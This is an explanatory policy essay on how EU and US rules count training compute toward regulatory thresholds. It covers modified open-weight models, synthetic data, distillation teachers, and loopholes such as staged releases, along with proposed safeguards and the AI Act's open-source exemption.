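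Fixed limits are easier to apply, because someone modifying a model doesn't need to know exactly how much compute the original took, only whether it was above the main threshold. But they allow very different amounts of training on models of different sizes. Under SB 1047's limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, someone could train a dense model with 400 billion parameters on about 12.5 trillion more tokens, but one with 2 trillion parameters on only about 2.5 trillion. Regulators also have to revise a fixed limit as computation gets cheaper and training methods improve, whereas a limit set as a fraction of the original compute rises automatically as the original models get larger.

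Both kinds of limit also work poorly when unconnected developers modify a model one after another. Suppose three developers in turn each add 30% to the training compute of the latest version of Kimi K2.5. The total rises from 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to 7.5 × 10^24, then 9.8 × 10^24, then 1.27 × 10^25. The third developer passes the EU's threshold, but none of the three has added more than a third to the compute of the model it downloaded. Together, the three additions equal about 120% of the compute used for Moonshot's original model.

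The Commission could count earlier modifications together with the new one and compare the sum with the first model in the series. But the third developer would then become a provider largely because of work by two unrelated developers, and a fourth would become one by adding a single round of light fine-tuning. A second condition, such as requiring the developer itself to add at least 10^24 FLOP, would exempt the fourth developer but not the third, which added 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for about $2 million and would still have to assess the model.

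## Open datasets, synthetic data and teacher models

A developer can also build on an earlier model without using its weights, by training on text the model generated. The EU counts much less upstream compute in that case than when a developer starts from the weights, and its rule for open data is close to the open-resource exclusion.

### What it costs to generate data

Generating text takes only the two operations per parameter per token that go into making predictions. For D tokens from a model with P active parameters, that comes to

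C_gen ≈ 2 × P × D

Active parameters are those a model uses to process a given token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, but many large models use only some of theirs.

D has to include text that the developer throws away, and any reasoning the model writes out before its answer. Suppose the developer generates n tokens for each one it keeps, then trains a student model with P_s parameters once on what it kept. For those tokens,

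generation compute ÷ training compute = (2 × P × n) ÷ (6 × P_s) = (n ÷ 3) × (P ÷ P_s)

If the teacher model is the same size as the model being trained and the developer keeps all of the teacher's answers, generating the data takes a third as much compute as training on it. If the developer keeps only one answer in ten, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training.

Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a model Microsoft released in 2024, used about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model. Microsoft generated the data with GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case, but developers have since used models to generate more than text. Moonshot used them to build entire practice environments for Kimi K2's post-training, including the tools, tasks and grading criteria. Counting the operations used to build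 these environments is much harder than counting those used to generate a file of text.

Generating data with a small model takes very little compute. A model with 10 billion active parameters can process a trillion tokens of web text and generate a trillion tokens of cleaner text using about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Whether a law counts the compute used to generate open data therefore matters mainly when a large model has generated trillions of tokens.

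### What the EU counts

Under the guidelines, a provider that trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible must count the operations used to generate it, including those for samples it discards. In the European Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the operations for all 100 count because the provider needed all of them to find the ten. A failed experiment in generating data does not count, because it informs only the people running it and not the model. The result is odd, since a provider that generates a million samples and uses a thousand must count the operations for all of them, but a provider that finds the whole million useless counts nothing.

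This part of the rule applies only to the 10^25 threshold, since the narrower count used at 10^23 leaves out data generation.

The Commission's exclusion of publicly accessible synthetic data is the closest provision in EU law to what Casper and colleagues propose, but it does not require the data to come from somebody else, so a provider could publish its own synthetic data to avoid counting it. The annex on compute also does not define "publicly accessible", so a dataset that anyone can buy might qualify, whereas Casper and colleagues would count a purchased dataset. The Commission's stated reason is that such data "may be indistinguishable" from other public data. That reason applies only to unlabelled text scraped from the web, but the exclusion also covers datasets whose publishers name the generating model and give the exact number of tokens.

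A better reason for the exclusion than the one the Commission gives is that a developer that downloads a dataset still has to do all the training itself, at six operations per parameter per token, whether a person or a model wrote the text. The developer's own compute is therefore a reasonable guide to the finished model's abilities. It can be a very poor guide when the developer downloads weights, because it then skips most of the training. Leaving out the compute behind open synthetic text also treats all public text alike, since nobody counts the effort of the people who wrote the rest of the web. This reasoning is weaker if a student model learns much more per token from a strong model's text than from ordinary text.

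Developers also use models to score and filter data. Running a 7-billion-parameter model over 15 trillion tokens of open data to select the best pages takes about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This compute probably counts, because the Commission's general rule is that providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Read literally, the rule would also cover filtering that the dataset's publisher did before release. The Commission's list of exclusions mentions only the generation of public synthetic data, but the list is illustrative, and it would make little sense to count the compute used to filter an open dataset when the compute used to generate one is excluded.

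**A worked example.** A developer trains a dense student model with 200 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. A larger model with 400 billion active parameters wrote 5 trillion of them, and the developer discarded nothing. Generating the data took

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

and training the student took

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

If the generated data is private, the total is 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU presumes that the student poses systemic risk. If anyone can download the data, the same student's total is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption doesn't apply. With a mixture of public and private synthetic data, the total would reach 10^25 FLOP at 3.5 trillion private tokens.

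The Commission's 30% margin of error is wide compared with these differences. An estimate of 1.12 × 10^25 is acceptable if the true figure is between 7.8 × 10^24 and 1.46 × 10^25. A developer that bought the data from a contractor and does not know how much the contractor discarded could easily misjudge which side of the threshold it is on.

### Leaving out the teacher

Both totals leave out the compute used to train the larger model, the teacher. In the original form of distillation, the student trains on the teacher's logits, the scores it assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than its chosen token alone. Developers now often train the student on the teacher's written answers as well.

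According to Epoch AI, a complete account of distillation must include the student's training, the teacher's training and the operations the teacher performs to produce its outputs. Training the student can take far less compute than training the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute.

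The Commission counts the compute used to train the student but not the compute used to train the teacher, which it calls a "parent" model. It doesn't mention logits, but its general rule suggests that a provider should count the compute used to produce them, even when the underlying text is public, because the teacher has to process all of that text. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters would use 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to process 6 trillion tokens.

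The teacher's compute is harder to separate from the student's when the two models train at the same time, as with Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta trained alongside a larger model called Behemoth. The same pass through the teacher can both train the teacher and supply the student's targets. A provider could reasonably count that pass as part of the teacher's training and leave it out of the student's total.

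If the teacher in the worked example trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as much as the student's. The table gives the student's total for four possible sources of the same 5 trillion tokens. It assumes that the student counts as a separate model from its teacher and, in the first three rows, that the developer keeps the data private.

| Source of the generated data | EU guidelines (FLOP) | Open-resource exclusion (FLOP) | Everything counted (FLOP) |
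|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own unreleased teacher | 1.12 × 10^25 | 4.72 × 10^25 | 4.72 × 10^25 |
| Another developer's open-weight teacher | 1.12 × 10^25 | 1.12 × 10^25 | 4.72 × 10^25 |
| Another company's closed model, through its API | 1.12 × 10^25 | 1.12 × 10^25, or more if the teacher's training counts | 4.72 × 10^25 |
| An open dataset that someone else published | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 4.72 × 10^25 |

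The EU's rule and the exclusion differ most for developers that train their own teacher models. Casper and colleagues consider distillation the most important loophole in compute accounting. They would count the teacher's compute because the developer paid for it.

Counting generation compute is also a weak substitute for counting the teacher's training compute, since a developer can transfer a good deal of skill with few tokens. Suppose a 32-billion-parameter teacher writes 100,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each for a student of the same size. Generating them takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the student on them takes another 1.9 × 10^20. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the two steps cost about $700 in total. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes institutions that fine-tuned open-weight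 models on fairly small datasets and quickly saw a material effect on capabilities, using far less than a third of the original compute. It does not report where the data came from, but a strong model's answers are an obvious candidate.

### From the draft to the final guidelines

The European Commission was stricter when it first consulted on these rules. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, published in April 2025, required providers to count synthetic data even if another company's model had generated it or they had obtained the dataset from a third party. It made no exception for public data. The Commission recognised that providers might not know how many outputs someone else had discarded, so it allowed reasonable estimates if providers documented their method.

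Casper and colleagues write that the Commission's draft supported counting teacher models used for distillation. That goes further than the text, which never mentions teachers or distillation. The draft covered activities that are part of training and those that feed directly into it, such as generating synthetic data. A teacher's answers clearly feed into the student's training, but it is less clear that the teacher's own training does, especially as the draft left out research and development before the large pre-training run. The draft therefore supports counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, but leaves open whether to count the compute used to train the teacher.

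The Commission's final guidelines, published in July, take the opposite position and allow the same distillation loophole that Casper and colleagues had criticised in the Frontier Model Forum's brief. The Commission explains why it leaves out public synthetic data but not why it leaves out parent models. Orrick, which compares the two versions point by point, notes the new list of exclusions but does not explain it either.

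The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train reward models, but includes the compute behind any weights that a provider merges into its model or starts from. It may be distinguishing compute that shaped the model's own parameters or training data from compute that trained some other network. If so, the rule is consistent, but it doesn't fit the reason for having a threshold, because the Commission wants to count whatever contributes to capabilities, and a better teacher model produces a better student model.

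There are also practical reasons for the change. One teacher can have dozens of students, and if the teacher's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP counted toward each of them, even a student small enough to run on a phone would be above the threshold. A company distilling someone else's closed model would usually not know what figure to report.

The draft was stricter about weights as well. A company that modified a model below 10^25 FLOP would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the combined total passed that threshold and the company knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original's compute. The Commission argued that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model's systemic risks. This rule would have closed the gap for originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

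### A provider's own students

Leaving parent models out of the count seems to conflict with the passage where the Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model. The Commission lists distillation there among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another. If a provider distils its flagship into a smaller version, the two may be a single model, in which case the flagship's pre-training surely counts.

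The passages can be reconciled, because one covers which versions share a set of duties and the other covers which operations a provider adds up. The Commission excludes parent compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so it foresaw that teacher and student could be the same model. The most sensible reading is that the provider doesn't add the teacher's training to the student's. But if the teacher alone is above 10^25 FLOP, the whole model, including its distilled version, is in the systemic-risk category. If the teacher took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the student 4 × 10^24, neither is above the threshold and the provider does not have to combine them. The text leaves some doubt, since the Commission also wants providers to include all compute that directly updates the model's parameters, and if teacher and student are the same model, both runs do.

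A student that goes through its own large pre-training run is probably a different model from its teacher. The draft expressly treated a second large pre-training run by the same company as creating a different model. The final version doesn't repeat this, but it still starts a model's lifecycle with a large pre-training run. On this reading, the student in the worked example, with 6 trillion training tokens, would be separate from its teacher even if the same company made both, and it would not inherit the teacher's category.

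DLA Piper reads the guidelines differently, as requiring anyone who distils or quantises a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP to take the original's compute into account. This makes sense for quantisation, which keeps the original's weights but stores them with less precision. A provider that quickly distils its own model also has to include the original's compute. But for a student that another company trains from scratch, DLA Piper's reading contradicts the exclusion of parent models. It also doesn't fit the narrower count that applies at 10^23 FLOP, because training a teacher does not update the student's parameters.

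**DeepSeek-V3 and R1.** Casper and colleagues' main example of the loophole is DeepSeek's reported budget of less than $6 million for V3. The example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek built the teacher, R1, on V3's base model, which the budget already covered. The budget leaves out only R1's additional training and the cost of generating its outputs.

If R1's training cost a fifth as much as the base model's, in line with Epoch AI's compute estimate for R1-Zero, it would add about $1.2 million to V3's budget. DeepSeek later said the training that turned the base model into R1 cost about $294,000, which would add only around 5%. Neither figure includes failed experiments, salaries or chip purchases, and the failed experiments alone could cost much more. The example therefore supports Casper and colleagues' broader complaint about narrow budgets better than it does their point about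 teachers.

It would not have changed V3's legal position either. By the earlier estimates, the May 2025 version of R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, including its base model. Adding that to V3's own total would count the base model twice and still give no more than about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The loophole matters more when the teacher needed much more training compute than the student and the two share no pre-training, as in the worked example.

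### Open and closed teachers

The EU's rule, unlike the open-resource exclusion, treats open and closed teacher models alike. The argument for distinguishing them is that any competitor could generate the same data from an open teacher, so it is already part of the capability floor.

But this argument also covers many closed teachers. Anyone can buy answers from a commercial model, unless the provider blocks them or its terms forbid training other models on the answers. The public already has access to what such a teacher can do, though at a price and with the provider's safeguards in place. If a developer never releases a teacher, nobody else can learn from it, so a student that picks up its abilities gives the public something new. A regulator that wants to count only some teachers would do better to choose them by whether they have been released than by whether they are open.

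The EU's rule is also weakest for unreleased teacher models. A company could train a teacher with 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house, and sell only students that each count for less than 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, some models used purely for internal processes are exempt from obligations, but systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant ones. The company might therefore have obligations for the teacher, although the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. The Commission can also designate a student as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

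To do that, the Commission has to know that a teacher model exists. According to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*, providers must disclose in their training summaries whether they used synthetic data from other AI models and, if so, name those models and describe how they were trained. These disclosures don't quantify the teacher's compute, but the Commission can use them to identify which student models to test.

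Counting a released teacher would also require deciding how much of its training compute to assign to each student. Assigning all of it to every student would put even very small students above the threshold, while dividing it by use would leave each student with a negligible share. If the teacher in the worked example generates 10^15 tokens over its lifetime, the student's 5 trillion tokens are 0.5% of the total, so the student is assigned 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP of the teacher's training. That share would halve if additional customers doubled the teacher's total output, although the student would be just as capable.

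New York's legislature avoided this calculation in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. That version classified a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. A regulator would have needed to know only whether the teacher was above the main threshold, and the cost condition exempted small students. The clause applied to both open and closed teachers. It may not have survived the amendments that brought the Act closer to California's SB 53, whose definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation.

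The student in the worked example would have met the cost condition, since at Heim and Koessler's prices its training cost about $5 million and generating the data cost another $2.8 million. But the clause would not have covered the student, because its teacher, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is well below New York's threshold of 10^26. The EU could adopt a similar clause with its own threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A student would then be presumed to pose systemic risk if its teacher did and its training cost more than a set amount. Developers that train such a student on an open teacher's outputs would have to use test results to contest the presumption, an option that developers of other models above the threshold already have.

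## Releasing components to lower the count, and the safeguards proposed

If developers may exclude the compute used to create open resources, they can lower their counts by openly releasing their own work. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It uses half of that to train a base model, publishes the weights, and then uses the other half to train the model further. Under an exclusion without safeguards, the finished model counts for only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's 10^25 threshold, although the company paid for all the compute. The company could do the same with synthetic data by generating and publishing the data before training on it. Two companies could also divide the work, with one publishing the base model and the other training it further.

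Casper and colleagues warn about this and propose safeguards, but they give no example of a developer that has released a component for this purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use hypothetical models to explain several related manoeuvres. Few examples may exist so far, because the main rules in force don't let a developer leave out its own open weights. The EU counts any weights that a provider starts from, whoever published them. Under California's SB 53, a company that trains both stages has used all the computing power, so both readings of the statute give the full total. Motive would also be hard to prove, since companies publish base models and datasets for many other reasons.

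Synthetic data is different because the EU does not count the compute used to generate it if it is publicly accessible, no matter who published it or when. In the earlier example, a student model was trained partly on 5 trillion tokens written by a larger model, and its total was 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP if the data stayed private. Each trillion tokens took 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate, so the developer could reduce the total to 10^25 FLOP by publishing the least valuable 1.5 trillion. It might even be able to publish them after training.

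Discarded samples make it easier to lower the count by releasing components. The European Commission counts a provider's discarded samples as part of the work of finding the ones it keeps, so publishing only the kept samples would seem to remove the compute for both from the count.

The Commission could close this gap by limiting the exclusion to data that someone else published before the provider began training. It could also try to interpret the current text that way, since a provider can distinguish the data it generated from other public data.

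### What a release costs the developer

Publishing the base model in the example gives competitors about $6.3 million worth of computation at Heim and Koessler's prices, and the exclusion lets them leave that computation out of their own counts too. A company whose advantage lies in its base model loses more than it gains from this, while one that publishes its weights anyway gives up nothing. A company could also publish the base model and keep the reinforcement-learning stage private, which may provide much of the finished model's value.

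Publishing data is cheaper. The 1.5 trillion tokens in the example took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate, or about $840,000 worth.

A release can also create duties. The European Commission treats the first upload of a general-purpose model to a public repository as placing it on the EU market. The company would therefore need a copyright policy and a public training summary for the base model, even if open release exempted it from some other duties. Outsiders could test the model, and copyright holders could read the summary. Publishing a dataset lets everyone inspect the data but does not have the same legal effect, because a dataset is not a model.

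If the base model took more than 10^25 FLOP, its provider has the systemic-risk duties as soon as it releases the base. Releasing a model in stages therefore avoids those duties only if each stage stays below the threshold. A model of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP needs two stages, but one of 6.6 × 10^25, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, would need seven. Staged release suits developers whose models are only slightly above a threshold, and there will probably be more of them. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, roughly half of which would be below 10^26.

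### The look-back rule

Casper and colleagues' main safeguard is a look-back rule. A developer would still count an open resource that it had released itself shortly before starting to develop the new model. They suggest six months as an example but don't explain the figure.

Suppose the company publishes its base in January and begins work on the next model seven months later, in August. None of the base's 9 × 10^24 FLOP counts toward the new model, although all of it would have counted if the company had begun in June. Waiting puts the company at a disadvantage, because its base gets older while competitors improve their models. But the company can work on other projects in the meantime, and the rule limits only how fast it can add compute. If each stage takes two months to train, the company could publish the fourth stage two years after the first. That model would have taken almost 4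 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the count for each stage would have stayed below 10^25.

The start date is also open to dispute. Casper and colleagues include data curation in development, so a project begins well before its main training run. A large laboratory curates data for several models at once and could plausibly choose a later start date for any one of them. If it releases the base after the project has begun, the look-back rule as worded does not apply. The base would then stay in the count only if "pre-existing" means existing before the project starts.

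The look-back rule can also affect developers that aren't trying to lower their count. Suppose a group of universities that publishes all its work releases a base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and three months later begins training it further with 4 × 10^24. Its count is 1.2 × 10^25. A company that downloads the same base model and gives it the same further training counts only 4 × 10^24. The universities could reasonably object, but the look-back rule hasn't penalised them for publishing, since their count would have been the same if they had kept the base model private. The unequal treatment comes from the exclusion, which lets the company leave out the compute used to train the base model.

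A simpler rule would have no time limit and make developers always count their own compute. The argument from missing records doesn't apply to a developer's own work, because the developer can keep the records. The capability-floor argument does apply, but anyone can use a released model from the first day, so that argument gives no reason to treat a release at seven months differently from one at five. The EU already has a rule much like this for weights, which treats a provider's later training as part of the same model.

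A permanent rule would be harsher for datasets. A developer that used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate an open dataset would have to add the full amount to every model it trained on that data. The EU already treats private datasets this way, so the developer would be no worse off than if it had kept the dataset private.

### Companies that each train one stage

To stop companies from dividing the stages between them, Casper and colleagues treat all the legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. If one partner publishes a base model and another trains it further, the look-back rule applies to both. They acknowledge that this works only if the companies have a formal agreement. Two companies with the same main investor could coordinate without one if the first announced what it would publish and when, and the second planned around it.

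A regulator could look for common ownership, shared funding or early access to the weights, any of which may be documented. The order of the releases is not enough to infer coordination, because publishing a base for others to improve is a normal part of open development. Casper and colleagues leave crowdsourced and federated projects to more detailed standards. In these projects, many participants may contribute to one model without contracts between them.

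The EU's rules depend less on showing that companies had an agreement. A company that has another develop a model for it and places the model on the market under its own name is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. If the companies are separate, the one-third rule applies to the second. In the example, the second company adds as much compute as the base model took, so it becomes the provider of a model with a total of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that the two companies planned this.

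The Commission has drafted a more direct rule for another part of the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes draft guidelines on high-risk systems under which regulators would assess split architectures as a whole to prevent circumvention. The components work together on one task, so recognising them as one system is easier than connecting two training runs months apart.

The table shows the compute counted toward the finished model in five cases. In each, producing the base model or synthetic data took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the final training took another 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

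| Component the developer builds on | Exclusion without safeguards (FLOP) | Exclusion with look-back rule and partner definition (FLOP) | EU guidelines (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own base, released three months earlier | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Its own base, released seven months earlier | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| A formal partner's base, released three months earlier | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
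| The base of a company with which it has only an informal understanding | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Its own synthetic data, published three months earlier | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |

### Itemised reports and cost thresholds

Casper and colleagues also want developers to submit itemised reports that outsiders can audit, like the financial records companies send to securities regulators. For each activity, the developer would state its purpose, explain how it relied on open resources, and give the calculation and the result. An auditor could then check who released a component and when. The developer would also have to justify any use of another proposed exemption, for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Otherwise, it could relabel ordinary training as safety work.

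The value of these reports depends on who has to file them. In the EU, a provider that reaches the systemic-risk threshold must notify the Commission of its estimated compute, to two significant figures, and describe how it made the estimate. A developer that stays below the threshold by excluding something sends no notification, so nobody routinely checks the exclusion. A better rule would base the filing duty on the total before exclusions, with a minimum for the developer's own compute to spare hobbyists. For example, a developer might have to file if the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP and it had added more than 10^24 FLOP itself, which would cost about $700,000.

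Even a complete report would not reveal an informal understanding between two companies. It would also give the regulator sensitive information that someone could steal, which Casper and colleagues accept as a drawback.

Their remaining safeguard is a separate cost threshold, so that duties begin when either compute or cost exceeds its limit. SB 1047 required exceeding both limits, so a developer could have avoided the duties by staying below either one. A developer that replaced machine-written training data with human-written data would lower its compute but might exceed the cost limit. Cost is also easier to check when a developer buys answers from a closed model, because the invoice shows the price but not the number of operations.

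Casper and colleagues exclude the money spent producing open resources as well as the compute, so free inputs don't count toward the cost threshold either. The company that publishes its base halfway through would count $6.3 million instead of $12.6 million, which would put it below a $10 million threshold. Their definition of development also leaves out human labour. A developer that bought human-written data from a contractor would presumably count the price as a purchase, but one that hired the writers itself could classify their pay as labour and exclude it.

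### Adjusting the count for reuse

Pistillo and Villalobos propose more technical corrections. For fine-tuning, they would add the extra compute to the original training only if it exceeds 15% of that amount, in one run or several together. They derive the figure from a scaling law under which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. By their estimate, a 2% fall in loss is the smallest that researchers can reliably distinguish from chance. Achieving it takes

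0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%. Adding up the runs would stop a developer from extending its model in many small steps.

A scaling law for loss is a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning improves a model. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would count, but o1's probably would not, although it greatly improved both models.

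Some kinds of reuse reduce the compute a developer needs, so even a complete count is lower. In model expansion, a developer copies the parameters of a small trained model into part of a larger one, which then learns faster than it would from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which expanded models reached the same performance with about half the compute, although training the small model had taken only 1% of the total. With savings of that size, a model that would have needed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 9 × 10^24, including the small model's training. If the small model were open and its training were left out of the count, the total would be almost the same.

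They propose a lower threshold for models that use such techniques. For expanded models, with estimated savings of 20% to 76%, the EU's threshold would fall to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 on a cautious estimate. For distillation, they assume savings of up to tenfold and would lower the threshold to 10^24. They apply the same figure to kickstarting and reincarnation, two reinforcement-learning techniques that use trained agents to speed up the training of a new one.

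These numbers are uncertain. Many come from small, older models such as BERT and GPT-2, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that the experiments weren't designed to measure such savings. Developers also keep finding new ways to save compute, and a regulator would need another threshold for each. Lowering the general threshold as methods improve would be easier to administer, but it would also affect developers that don't use the newest techniques.

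### Capability tests and designation

A regulator that tests the finished model doesn't need to know which of its components were open. EU law partly works this way, because the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. A provider that publishes 1.5 trillion tokens to get down to the threshold avoids the presumption, but the duties still apply if its model is capable enough.

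The presumption matters in practice because, unless the Commission adopts further rules on benchmarks, a provider has to notify it only when a model exceeds the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a systemic-risk model. The provider of a highly capable model with a low count could therefore have systemic-risk duties without the Commission knowing that the model belongs in the category.

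The Commission can then designate the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider's duties apply from when it learns of the decision, and it has to wait at least six months before it can ask for a reassessment. If the provider crossed the threshold without notifying the Commission, its duties instead date from the crossing and it may have to pay a fine. Designation is a useful backstop but slow, since a model with a low count may be on the market for months before the Commission acts. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them.

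A test result also depends on the tools and computing power the testers allow. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 performs significantly better with tools than without them, although its training compute is the same. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a coding benchmark on which using a thousand times as much compute to answer improved performance more than a hundredfold increase in training compute would. A test with a small budget could therefore miss what a well-funded user could do with the model.

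*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group prepared after the veto of SB 1047, describes risk evaluations as a promising basis for thresholds but warns of practical issues. Developers may also lack the information needed for thresholds based on a model's effects after release, especially if the model is open. The experts advise against using training compute alone, but they think it may still be the most attractive measure of a developer's inputs because the alternatives are difficult to calibrate across companies.

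### Rules for developers instead of models

Legislators could also regulate large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the same approach because thresholds for models become outdated. Thresholds written before reasoning training became common would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier. Researchers are also working on continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing, and this could make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

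Publishing a component would not help a company avoid a rule based on its revenue or research budget. In the example, both are much the same whether the company trains its model in one stage or two. But this works only if the rule replaces the compute threshold or applies independently of it. The $500 million revenue test in SB 53 does neither, because it adds duties only for developers that already have a model above 10^26 operations.

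Revenue is fairly easy to verify, but a revenue threshold would miss a new laboratory with large investments and no sales. A wealthy company could also move its training to a subsidiary without revenue, unless the law counted the revenue of the whole group. *The California Report* raises the opposite problem, that a threshold based on company size may cover large firms in other industries that are only exploring AI.

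Spending on AI research would be a closer measure than turnover, since it would include a laboratory with no sales and exclude a supermarket chain's revenue from groceries. But regulators would have to decide which salaries, chips and shared projects count as AI research, which would raise many of the same disputes as counting compute.

Rules based on revenue or research spending would not cover a small company that spends little to make a powerful open model much more dangerous, such as the imaginary developer whose version of GLM-5.3 writes browser exploits for $10 each.

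## Open release of the finished model and who carries the duties

The EU's AI Act exempts providers from several duties if they release a general-purpose model openly. The exemption does not change a model's compute total, but a model with a high enough total loses it. Whether an open model keeps the exemption can therefore depend on how the law counts open inputs.

### What the EU exemption covers

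According to the European Commission, three duties no longer apply. The provider doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. It doesn't have to write separate documentation for companies that build the model into their own products. A provider outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint an authorised representative inside it.

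The provider still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It also has to publish a summary of the training content, since open weights reveal little about the data. Open release would therefore not have excused the companies that the AI Office contacted in August 2026 about missing summaries. Mondaq reports that these companies had not taken part in informal compliance talks, and that the AI Office also asked them how they comply with copyright rules.

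The exemption makes things harder for companies that build on the model, because the provider does not have to give them documentation covering the type and origin of the training data and how it was selected. A company that puts an exempt model into medical software, for example, may have to research the training data itself, starting with only the public summary.

### Licence, payment and published information

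To qualify, a model needs a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission says a licence does not qualify if it restricts use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, requires a separate licence for some commercial uses, or caps the number of users. A publisher may verify its users' identities for security reasons, but it may not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. It may also require attribution, or require people to share modified versions on the same terms.

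The licence can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular users. A ban on developing weapons would probably be acceptable, but a ban on using the model's outputs to train competing models probably would not, because it protects the publisher's business rather than the public.

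These conditions are stricter than those for the exclusion. Meta can't claim the exemption for Llama 3 because the licence has a user cap, but a start-up that trains the model further could still use the exclusion to leave Meta's compute out of its own total.

The provider also can't charge for access, even indirectly. The Commission treats it as monetisation if a provider gives academics free access but charges businesses, or offers the model only on its own website and shows visitors paid advertising. Collecting users' personal data also counts as monetisation, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially from it. The provider can still sell optional services, such as support or premium tools, alongside the published weights.

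Finally, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities, its limitations and what someone needs to integrate it into a product. The provider does not have to publish training compute, and the exemption also lifts the duty to record computing resources in the technical documentation, so there may be no official record of how much compute was used to train an open model. Without that record, a developer that wants to train the model further has to estimate the figure or rely on the Commission's much stricter default limit.

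The EU could solve this by granting the exemption only if the publisher discloses the compute figure. This would be very little extra work for the publisher, which already needs a rough figure to know whether its model is below 10^25 FLOP.

All these details come from the guidelines of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026, which could be a misprint or refer to a revised version.

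### When an open model loses the exemption

The exemption ends if the model is in the systemic-risk category. The provider must then meet the three lifted duties as well as all the systemic-risk duties.

The company in the first example downloaded a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and added 2.4 × 10^24. Suppose it publishes its version under a qualifying licence. If open resources don't count, its total is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and it keeps the exemption. If they do count, its total is 1.14 × 10^25, the EU presumes systemic risk, and the company loses the exemption even though it has published everything the exemption requires.

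Under the current guidelines, this company wouldn't need the exemption, because it added less than a third of the original compute and so isn't a provider. The developer that added 4 × 10^24 FLOP to an open model of 8 × 10^24 is a provider. It can't use the exemption because the EU counts the full 1.2 × 10^25, but it could if open resources were excluded from the count.

For synthetic data, the counting rule already makes this difference in EU law. The student model in the earlier example has a total of 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP if its synthetic training data is private and 7.2 × 10^24 if the data is public. Two developers could publish identical weights under identical licences, and only the one that also published the data would keep the exemption. The AI Act doesn't require open data for the exemption, but the counting rule can in effect require it for a model near the threshold.

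A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the category when the provider learns of the decision, and the exemption should then apply again. The duties continue until then, so a small laboratory might complete documentation that it no longer needs after the decision.

### Open models under the two American rules

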